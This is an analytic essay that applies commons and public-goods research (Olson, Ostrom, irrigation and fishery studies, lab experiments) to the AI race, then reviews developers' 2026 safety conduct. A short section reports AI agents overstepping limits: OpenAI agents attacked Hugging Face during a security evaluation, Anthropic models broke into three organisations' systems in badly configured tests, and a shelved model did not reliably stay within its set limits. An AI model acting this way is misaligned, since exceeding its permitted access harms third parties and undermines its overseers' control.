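The AI race experiment gave every player the same prize and the same speeds. Research on shared resources has long had to deal with unequal participants, because farmers on one canal own different amounts of land and fishers on one coast own different boats. A resource is a commons if each user can deplete it and keeping people out is hard. A public good, such as a flood wall, also benefits people who did nothing to provide it, but one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. In both cases, whoever holds back or does the work bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to free-ride, or leave the effort to others. Developers who would all be safer in a slower race face the same temptation.

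In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that free access to a commons ruins it, because a herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. Elinor Ostrom answered him in 1990, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) recounts in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed under their own rules, some for centuries, and pointed out that Hardin's pasture had no rules. Later researchers asked whether such rules survive when users are very unequal.

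### One large member and many small ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson gave the classic argument that inequality helps. The larger a member's share of a common benefit, the more likely they are to gain from providing it, even if they pay the full cost. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson call this the Olson effect in *Unequal Irrigators*.

Suppose ten farmers share a canal. Cleaning it costs 20 and adds 50 to the village's harvest, which is divided in proportion to land. If all ten own the same amount, each gains 5, so none will pay the 20 alone. If one farmer owns half the land, that farmer gains 25 and will clean the canal alone for a net gain of 5. The other nine pay nothing and gain about 2.8 each.

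The large farmer still does less than the village needs. If a second cleaning would cost another 20 and add 30, the village would gain 10, but the large farmer would get only 15 of the 30 and so wouldn't do it. Olson's argument implies that unequal groups will provide something where equal groups provide nothing, but not that they will provide enough.

Start-up costs strengthen the argument, because a dam is useless until it is finished and a rich farmer may be the only person able to raise the money for it. Local elites helped set up irrigation schemes in India, China and Japan, although Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson note that these elites had political power as well as wealth. In Ha Nchele, a village in Lesotho, a rotational grazing scheme succeeded partly because the chief owned the most livestock and so had the most to gain.

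### Why more inequality can help or hurt

Baland and Platteau (1997), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons*, conclude that wealth inequality has an ambiguous effect in an unregulated commons, partly because it creates small users as well as large ones. A small user gets little of the benefit of conserving, and may take as much as it can while the large user limits its own use.

In a model by Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan, the two effects work against each other. A simpler example has two fishers sharing a stock of 100 fish, and each can catch a percentage of the fish equal to their percentage of the boats. Any fish left after the first season multiply by 2.2 before the second, when the fishers divide them in the same proportions. Each fisher either waits until the second season or fishes in both.

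| Shares of the boats | Who waits | Fish left this season | Total catch over two seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Both | 100 | 220 |
| 60% and 40% | Larger only | 60 | 172 |
| 80% and 20% | Larger only | 80 | 196 |
| 100% and 0% | The only fisher | 100 | 220 |

With 40% of the boats, the smaller fisher would get 88 by waiting but 93 by fishing in both seasons (40 now and 53 later). Waiting is better only for a fisher with at least 45% of the boats, because a smaller one would leave too much of the regrown stock to its rival. Moderate inequality therefore does the most damage, and further inequality reduces it. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also find this U-shaped relationship between inequality and conservation.

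In this example, inequality destroys cooperation between two fishers but creates some among three. If three fishers each had a third of the boats, all would be below 45%, so all would fish at once, for a total catch of 100. If one had 60% and the other two had 20% each, the large one would wait and the total would rise to 172.

A regulation needs the users' consent. Baland and Platteau (1998), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II*, show that when regulators have only imperfect instruments, a rule that leaves every user better off can achieve less as inequality increases. In the South Texas shrimp fishery, for example, quotas tailored to each fisher were impractical, so the only feasible rule was the same quota for everyone. The most productive fishers would have had to cut back most and could have lost from the rule, which gave them a reason to oppose it. *The ambiguous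 impact of inequality on local resource management* (1999) concludes that better-endowed people contribute more when contributions are voluntary, but that inequality makes any regulation harder for everyone to accept.

### Wealth, interest and identity

Users of a shared resource differ in more than wealth. In *Heterogeneity is not necessarily bad*, part of a 1996 book for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Baland and Platteau distinguish differences in culture, in interests, and in endowments such as land or skill. They argue that cultural differences and especially conflicting interests are serious obstacles to cooperation. People with unequal endowments may still want the same thing, though some want it more than others.

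The distinction helps reconcile field studies that seem to conflict. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson compare five studies of village projects, by Tang, Lam, Bardhan, Dayton-Johnson and Khwaja.

| Study | Projects | Link with unequal income or wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tang | 27 irrigation systems in published case studies | High rule-following and good upkeep in 89% of systems with low income inequality, 75% with moderate and 17% with high |
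| Lam | 127 irrigation systems in Nepal, plus nearly 25 more | Worse water delivery and lower productivity, but no clear effect on physical condition |
| Bardhan | 48 irrigation units in Tamil Nadu, India | Worse canal upkeep, most conflict at middling inequality, no clear effect on rule-following |
| Dayton-Johnson | 54 irrigation systems in Guanajuato, Mexico | Worse upkeep overall |
| Khwaja | 123 infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan | Worst upkeep at middling inequality |

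Most of these studies found worse outcomes where participants were more unequal, and two found the U shape. Tang's percentages are the most striking, but they come from only 27 cases and must represent 8 of 9, 9 of 12 and 1 of 6. Surveys of surviving community-run systems also leave out communities that never managed to organise, so they may miss the places where differences among participants did the most harm.

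Studies of forests find weaker effects. In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, Varughese and Ostrom (2001) found that differences among users did not strongly predict how much 18 forest user groups in Nepal did together. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe the paper's correlation between wealth disparity and collective activity as modest and negative. With 18 groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.47 would not be statistically significant, so the study rules out a very strong effect but not a moderate one. *Institutions and collective action*, also on Nepalese forests, finds no clear effect either. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, which covers 54 forest communities in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, finds that wealth inequality reduced cooperation only when it was very high. Cooperation was also lower where the people most able to contribute were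 not those with the most reason to.

In 2004, Poteete and Ostrom reviewed studies by an international network of forestry researchers. They concluded that neither a group's size nor the differences among its members have a uniform effect, and that institutions can reduce those differences or compensate for them.

Studies more consistently found that conflicts of interest weaken cooperation, particularly where some users can leave. In Mali, drought forced herders to sell animals to traders and officials in the towns. These absentee owners wanted open grazing wherever their herds might go and had little reason to protect any one pasture. Off Katsuura in Japan, local line fishers learned from childhood not to take young mackerel. Industrial fleets, which could move elsewhere if the stock then ran out, caught fish of every size until it collapsed. Bardhan's irrigation study found worse upkeep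 in villages with better bus or telephone links to a city, which suggests that outside opportunities weaken cooperation even when nobody has left.

Identity matters mostly because people care less about the disapproval of outsiders. In Tamil Nadu, irrigation units where at least three-quarters of the farmers belonged to one caste had less conflict over water, but their farmers did not follow the rules any better. In Guanajuato, systems that drew farmers from more communities had worse canals. A study of 46 irrigation systems in the Philippines found that the number of villages had no such effect.

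### Rules that give unequal users a common interest

Some communities deal with inequality by changing what each person gains from cooperation, without redistributing wealth. The main conflict on a canal is between farmers at the head, who get water first, and those at the tail. The Zanjera irrigation communities of the Philippines divide their land into blocks at different distances from the water, and each share includes one parcel in every block. Every farmer therefore has some land near the head and some near the tail, and wants water to reach both.

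In the South Indian villages that the political economist Robert Wade studied, both large and small landowners had scattered plots, partly because of inheritance. The largest owners had the greatest interest in a working system and paid much of the cost of organising it, as Olson would predict. But according to the FAO text, rich farmers whose land lies just below the canal outlets can get enough water without anyone's help, and may block an organisation that would limit their use. The inequality of wealth is the same in both cases, and whether rich farmers lead or obstruct the organisation depends only on where their land lies.

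Rules can also keep incompatible users apart. Fishers in Valença, Brazil, stopped a violent conflict over new techniques by dividing their estuary into zones, one for each technique. In one of the villages Wade studied, the irrigation council balanced its seats between two hostile factions and decided by consensus.

However, powerful participants often write the rules. Varughese and Ostrom find that good rules can overcome differences among participants when the people who control rule-making benefit from working to improve them. On one hill canal in Himachal Pradesh, a local landowner persuaded farmers from six villages to write down a timetable for sharing the water. On another, high-caste farmers got water frequently although most of their fields were at the tail end of the canal, while low-caste farmers nearer the channel got too little. About 86% of the low-caste farmers there said they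 would prefer the government to run the canal, compared with 30% of the high-caste farmers. A background paper for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) adds that in community forestry the burdens of cooperation often fall mainly on the poor and on women. Olson described the opposite pattern, in which small participants live off the efforts of large ones.

### Unequal players in the laboratory

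Experimenters can assign each difference between participants separately, while field studies can't easily separate wealth from what accompanies it. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) varied both how much participants could give and how productive their contributions were. Overall welfare was highest when the more productive people also had more to give. When the less productive people had more, cooperation quickly broke down.

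A two-player calculation shows why. In one illustration by Hauser and colleagues, one player has 25 points and the other 75, and one player's gifts multiply by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3. Suppose that the two players divide the resulting pot equally and that each stops giving for good if the other ever gives nothing. The last column is the lowest chance of another round at which both players would keep giving everything. (The calculations are new, and the first two rows use the average productivity of 1.6.)

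| Endowments | Productivity | Each player's payoff if both give everything | Lowest chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 25% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 75% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 37% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 23% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 72.5 | None is high enough |

Unequal endowments alone make cooperation much harder, because the richer player gains only 5 from it. If productivity also differs, cooperation is easier when the more productive player has the larger endowment than when endowments are equal. In the last row, the richer player gets 72.5 from full cooperation and 75 from keeping everything, so it has no incentive to give everything even if the players are certain to meet again.

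The problem in that last row comes partly from requiring both players to give the same fraction of what they have, because the richer player then loses at any fraction. If the poorer player instead gives all 25 points and the richer gives half of its 75, they end with about 48 and 86, and both do better than without cooperation. This bargain could hold if the chance of another round were at least 55%. Hauser and colleagues' participants could choose how much to give, so they could have tried a similar bargain, but cooperation still broke down.

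A later theoretical paper, *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024), compares the distribution of endowments that maximises group welfare with the one that makes cooperation most resilient. Both give more to the more productive players, but the resilient one is less unequal.

An experiment by Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) comes closer to simulating a shared catastrophe. Groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120, and a group that failed had a 50% chance of losing all its remaining money. Each player began with €40 and could give up to €4 a round. In the equal groups, every player had to give €2 in each of the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, three players had to give €4 in each of those rounds and the other three had to give nothing, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40.

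Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal ones. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern in the field studies. When players could announce how much they intended to give, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. To reach the target and finish with the same savings, the richer players each had to give €20 more and the poorer ones €8 more. Unequal groups tended to succeed when the richer players gave more early on, and announcements let those players show that they intended to.

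In both field and laboratory studies, inequality helped when those with the most resources also gained the most from the shared benefit or could contribute to it most productively. It hurt when the well-off could manage alone or leave, when a uniform rule left them worse off, or when groups disagreed about what they were trying to protect.

### A model of norms among AI researchers

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies this way of thinking to voluntary codes of AI ethics. In the model, 100 AI researchers form groups, such as laboratories or university departments, and each researcher either follows a proposed norm or ignores it. Everyone starts with the same endowment b, and those who follow the norm give up a fraction c of it. If the share of followers in a group reaches a threshold p*, nobody loses anything more. Otherwise, with probability r, everyone in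 the group loses a fraction m of the endowment.

A follower's sacrifice therefore matters only when the group is exactly one follower short of the threshold. If P is the probability of that, following the norm is better on average when P × r × m is greater than c. The table assumes a threshold of one half, an expected loss rm of 50% and a large population in which half the members follow the norm. (These figures are also new calculations from the model's payoffs.)

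| Group size | Chance that one person's choice is decisive | Highest cost worth paying, as a share of the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

Researchers in the model copy others instead of making this calculation. They use the same kind of rule as in Han and colleagues' race game, with occasional random changes. If the cost is high, nearly everyone ends up ignoring the norm. At lower costs, a mixture of followers and non-followers can also last, but the population may still spend most of its time with hardly any followers. In rare cases, everyone ends up following the norm.

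LaCroix and Mohseni recommend keeping the burden of a norm low, working through small groups, letting people join voluntarily and estimating the risks accurately. They also advise against bundling many demands. If a laboratory is 90% likely to accept each of five independent demands, it is 59% likely to accept all five. They have weaker grounds for suggesting that overstating a danger may do less harm than understating it, because their model leaves out the possibility that people stop believing later warnings.

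The players all have the same endowment, cost and estimate of the risk, and differ only in the strategy they currently follow. Giving them unequal endowments would not by itself bring back the Olson effect, because the cost and the possible loss are both fractions of the endowment. A player with three times the endowment would bear three times the cost to avoid three times the loss, so its best choice would be the same.

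This changes if the cost of following the norm is fixed. Suppose it is 0.2 for every player in the table's group of ten. Following the norm is worth about 0.12 to a player with an endowment of 1, who ignores it, and about 0.37 to a player with an endowment of 3, who follows it. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a developer's safety costs rise in proportion to its size. Writing a safety test costs about the same for any developer, but pausing a training run costs more when the run is larger.

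The model also contains no race. A researcher who ignores the norm avoids the burden of following it but wins nothing from those who follow it. Each group also suffers only from its own failure, which is why small groups do so well. If one laboratory's failure could harm everyone, splitting the population into smaller groups would not make each person's choice more decisive, because the whole population would still share the danger.

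### What carries over to a race

Frontier developers are few, which should make restraint easier for them than for most villages. The irrigation units in Tamil Nadu averaged 53 households, the Mexican systems 123 and the Nepalese systems 585 water users. FAO's *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* explains that people in small groups know more about each other and keep a larger share of the benefit of their own restraint. It also gives examples of large groups that succeeded because they had shared norms, a recognised authority or a common outside threat.

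Repeated dealings support cooperation more reliably in the villages than among AI developers. A farmer who takes too much water this year will need the neighbours' help next year, and they can retaliate by withholding it. Developers also meet repeatedly, with each new generation of AI models, but a decisive lead could end the competition. In the race models, retaliation can come too late when a single round decides a short race. Judging by the calculation based on Hauser and colleagues' numbers, a gap in resources would make developers stop cooperating sooner as the end approached, unless the developer with more resources was also more productive.

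Monitoring is also easier in the villages than among AI developers. Farmers at the tail of a canal notice when the water stops, and neighbours who share a small section can watch one another, whereas a laboratory can hide its progress from rivals for months. Even where users can see one another, detailed rules for each user may be too hard to enforce, as the shrimp fishery shows. That leaves only uniform rules, which the strongest users have the most reason to resist. A leading AI developer confident of winning could likewise resist a common speed limit.

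Findings about exit are harder to apply to AI developers. The industrial fleets that emptied one fishing ground could move to another, but no developer could escape a global catastrophe. That should make developers more like the local fishers, whose living depended on their own coast. Unlike those fishers, though, a developer that drops out of the race still shares the danger from its rivals. Some developers can escape harms that stop short of catastrophe, since a parent company with other businesses can survive a failure in AI that would ruin a company that works only on AI.

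The prize for winning weakens the analogy most. Suppose that restraint by one large developer lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The developer would lose 200 in a disaster, so restraint is worth 20 to it, and it will take precautions that cost 12 even if no one else does. A smaller developer with 50 to lose gains only 5 from the same reduction in risk, so it free-rides. This is Olson's argument, and it holds if the 12 is the only cost. But if restraint also lowers the large developer's chance of winning a prize of 100 by 15 percentage points, the total cost rises to 27, which exceeds the benefit of 20, and the developer no longer holds back. The large farmer on the canal does not face this problem, because cleaning the canal does not cause the farmer to lose land to the small farmers.

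Olson's argument also requires that the large member be able to provide the benefit alone. One farmer can clean a canal for everyone, but one developer can't make the race safe if the risk depends on whoever is least careful. A single developer can reduce the risk more if each developer adds to it separately. Li Gan's model works this way, but a laboratory that slows sharply on its own still ends up worse off in it.

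Olson's argument applies better to safety research than to slowing down, because one developer can pay for a method that all of them then use. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply his idea to great powers, which might set and enforce safety standards for their own benefit and thereby also protect others. They add that uncoordinated action by such powers could make the race worse, and that some safety work advances capabilities, which makes states and companies reluctant to share it.

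Villages can also learn from small failures, since farmers who neglect a canal get a poor harvest and can clean it the following year. Irreversible harm removes this advantage. Graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's principles for lasting commons, start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence, which works only if a first offence is survivable. In an AI race, they could still work for early offences, such as a skipped test or a late disclosure, but they would be useless against a deployment that had already caused a catastrophe.

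The field studies are therefore weak evidence about how often rival developers will show restraint, but better evidence about which kinds of difference to look for. Developers with unequal resources can still adopt a common rule if the leader expects to gain from the rule. A developer that believes it can manage the danger alone is more like the rich farmer beside the canal outlet. One whose aims conflict with its rivals' is more like the industrial fleet.

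### Sharing the inputs to AI

In recent work, Garrido-Merchán uses the word commons differently, describing an AI commons in which communities jointly manage data, computing power, models, knowledge and tests, or energy. Examples include cooperatives that pool their members' data and public computing facilities such as the European Union's EuroHPC. He classifies these arrangements by Ostrom's principles, such as clear boundaries, rules made by the people they affect, and monitoring. Computing power fits the original idea of a commons well, because two users can't run different jobs on the same chip at once. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but the capacity to maintain and host it is limited.

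Shared ownership settles who may use these resources and on what terms, but it does not commit anyone to go slowly. A developer could train on cooperatively owned data and still cut its safety tests to beat a rival, and a public computing centre could allow another competitor to enter. That could raise the danger, depending on the race, since having more developers increases the risk in only some of the models above. Two private companies could also agree to slow down without sharing any data or chips.

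In a race, time is the resource most like a shared pasture. Each developer that speeds up leaves everyone less time to do safety research before dangerous systems arrive, just as each extra animal leaves less grass. The tests in Garrido-Merchán's knowledge layer may be the most useful overlap between the two kinds of commons. If rivals jointly owned a set of safety tests and let outsiders run them on every developer's systems, they could see some of what the others were doing, as neighbours on a canal easily can.

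## How the leading AI developers differ and what they did under pressure

Whether AI developers would share safety tests or slow down together depends partly on what kind of organisations they are. In a race model, a developer's type stays fixed during the race. Real developers count as different types only if the differences between them last and affect what they do when caution puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek clearly differ in ownership and income, but it is much less clear from their conduct in 2026 that these differences changed how they raced.

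### Owners, income and position

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission. A developer that publishes weights helps others catch up, and it cannot withdraw the model if a danger appears later.

| Developer | Who controls it | Main source of money | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with a trust that elects most directors | Sales of its Claude models, and investors | Keeps them |
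| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation that appoints the board | Sales of ChatGPT and its models, and investors | Keeps those of its strongest models |
| Google DeepMind | Google's parent company, Alphabet | Advertising and cloud computing | Keeps those of its strongest models |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Advertising | Publishes some, keeps others |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's other businesses, and investors | Has published some older models |
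| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Began with money from his hedge fund | Publishes them |

Anthropic has the most unusual structure. It listed its shares in November 2026 but kept most of the votes from the buyers. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that the founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose five members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

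In the selection argument, investors abandon a developer that goes too slowly. Anthropic's new shareholders can sell their shares but cannot vote the founders out, so the founders have some room to go slower than the market would like, and also to be less careful than they promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that the public must simply trust the founders.

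Customers and suppliers still put pressure on the founders. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needs a steady stream of new models to stay competitive. But Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so a delay of a few months would not have bankrupted it.

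Race models usually treat rivals' payoffs as separate, but these companies profit from one another. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. A rival earning that much from Anthropic has less reason to want it to fail. In the capability model with unequal enmity, a runner-up with less enmity toward the leader lets the leader be safer. But the same contracts also give Anthropic the computing power to go faster.

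Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The developers' ranking also changes quickly. In thezvi's judgment, Anthropic lost ground in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. A developer's position in the race is therefore a poor basis for classifying it.

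### An independent comparison of safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers' safety practices twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel of experts grades nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). The panel works from public information and the companies' answers.

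The table compares the summer scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December and covered eight companies.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 1.10 (6th) | 4th |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) |
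| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) |

The top three look like stable types. They kept their order, and the gaps between their scores are much larger than any change in those scores. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03. The others look less stable. In December, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a small improvement could move a company up several places. xAI and DeepSeek then each lost roughly half of their scores in seven months.

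However, the index measures policies and disclosure better than conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. A company that publishes more about its precautions gives the panel more to reward. Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01 between the two editions, although the company withdrew its best-known safety promise in that time. Either the panel gave that promise little weight or improvements elsewhere made up for it.

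### What developers said they would stop for

OpenAI made an unusually generous promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A developer that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival. However, the charter lets OpenAI judge which rivals qualify, and OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, the only company that scores above it in the index.

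In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment that had included a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause.

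A model of identical developers predicts the February decision well, since none of them would accept the disadvantage of stopping alone. A capability-gap model does too, because the new policy makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead. A model of differing aims can also explain why a developer known for caution gave up a cautious promise. In the Careful/Fast game, even a developer that greatly fears disaster goes Fast if it knows that its rival will. Since all three models can explain the decision, it is weak evidence for any of them.

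How a developer acts once it is ahead is a better test. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. A capability-gap model predicts this delay, but one would also expect it from a leader who wants to be careful. The delay counts against the view that Anthropic would always rather race. But the account is Amodei's own, and a company can keep using a model for its own research while withholding it from customers.

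### Pauses after incidents with agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then paused some work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had halted some security evaluations and its riskier training environments for several weeks.

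OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said that it did so "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

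These pauses are hard to explain with a simple capability-gap model. OpenAI did not have a wide lead, and under that model a developer in a close race should cut precautions rather than add them. The pauses also don't fit a model of identical developers in which the only danger is shared, since that danger remains if a rival keeps racing.

Private risk explains the pauses better. A developer that causes an incident can lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators, even if the incident does no lasting harm to anyone else. As in the private-risk version of the Careful/Fast game, a large enough loss of this kind keeps a developer careful even against a fast rival. A model of identical developers can therefore predict the pauses if it includes the incidents.

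As far as the public record shows, OpenAI paused more than Anthropic. Differences in aims would have suggested the opposite, since Anthropic ranked higher in the index. OpenAI's agents had also caused the most prominent incident, so the severity of each company's incident predicts the pauses better than its index rank does.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was different from stopping training. It cost OpenAI sales, but it would have slowed the race only if OpenAI also stopped using the model to build the next one. Holding back a product might even speed up the race if it frees computing power for research.

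### A proposal to slow down together

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, including China. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

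Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat, however, Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

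A limit that binds every developer would tend to preserve their current ranking, which suits a leader better than a company trying to catch up. A model based on capability gaps would therefore have predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would support such a limit and that Meta would oppose it. It would not have predicted Musk's support, or perhaps Hassabis's. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier at the time and that others would find it hard to catch up.

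A model in which developers have different aims can explain why rivals in different positions agreed, because people who fear a disaster will want a common rule whatever their position. But xAI had just received a failing grade for its safety practices, so Musk's endorsement is weak evidence of how his company would behave.

A model of identical developers easily explains the essay and what followed. In such a model, every developer would gain from a common rule, and none slows down much without it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and by early October OpenAI and Google were also launching products. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that all four companies whose heads endorsed restraint kept launching products.

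Altman's quick reply could reflect copying as well as incentives. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's explanation of how safety practices spread. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, rivals copy a careful developer because it attracts staff, even if it isn't earning more than they are. However, this evidence comes from the head of Anthropic, and the story benefits his company.

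Felstead explains that rival laboratories may avoid an agreement to pause because competition law restricts deals that limit output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. Critics called the September agreement a cartel. The absence of a joint slowdown therefore doesn't show that developers secretly opposed one.

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a smaller deal to test each other's models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. The deal would cover only models already on sale, so neither company could use it to see how fast the other was progressing internally.

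Governments offered little help. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to self-police, with internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and, as Gan's model assumes, sets no limit on speed. Meta signed it two weeks after Zuckerberg had rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Because the accord requires so little of the companies, signing it does not distinguish careful developers from reckless ones, and in all three models, every developer would sign.

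### Acceleration and delay at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that number. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

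Anthropic was speeding up while its head asked the industry to slow down. That fits a close race between developers of any type. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic cut corners, because METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Developers in the race models choose their speed, but much of Anthropic's extra speed came from better tools, and it would have had to hold back deliberately to keep its earlier pace.

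On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had begun to do so. Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay. He called it substantial given how close the competition is, and a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead over a rival.

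The delay seems smaller compared with METR's estimate. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic makes two years of progress in one. Progress did not stop completely, but even a full six-week halt would leave the company with nearly 1.8 years of progress that year.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference matters because Anthropic completes new models often. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October. If new models arrive every month or two, a 14-day wait delays the use of each one only briefly, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could last until its successor is ready.

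A model of identical developers wouldn't predict that one company would delay alone, unless it lost little by doing so. A capability-gap model fits somewhat better, because Anthropic had by then regained the lead. So does a model of differing aims, because Anthropic did a little pacing alone even though its prospectus, by thezvi's reading, had treated pacing as something for the whole industry. But Amodei presents these steps as experiments and not as permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic can therefore drop them if it starts to lose too much by continuing.

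Google, meanwhile, launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source because it is a repost on a partisan site. Developers plan and train such models months in advance, so Google might have launched these even if no other developer had paused. In January, Hassabis supported a pause that every competitor would join, and these pauses did not include every competitor. He could therefore have described his aims accurately even if they had no effect on Google's releases.

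### Promises and checked actions

| What developers announced | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI would give outside evaluators the access of an employee | Evaluators have some access, but less than the companies promised, according to thezvi |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation in September | Mainly OpenAI's own statements |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks | Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, but no outsider saw the original schedule |
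| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research | Amodei names no one who checks it |
| Six companies accepted the White House accord | They signed it, but nobody can enforce it |

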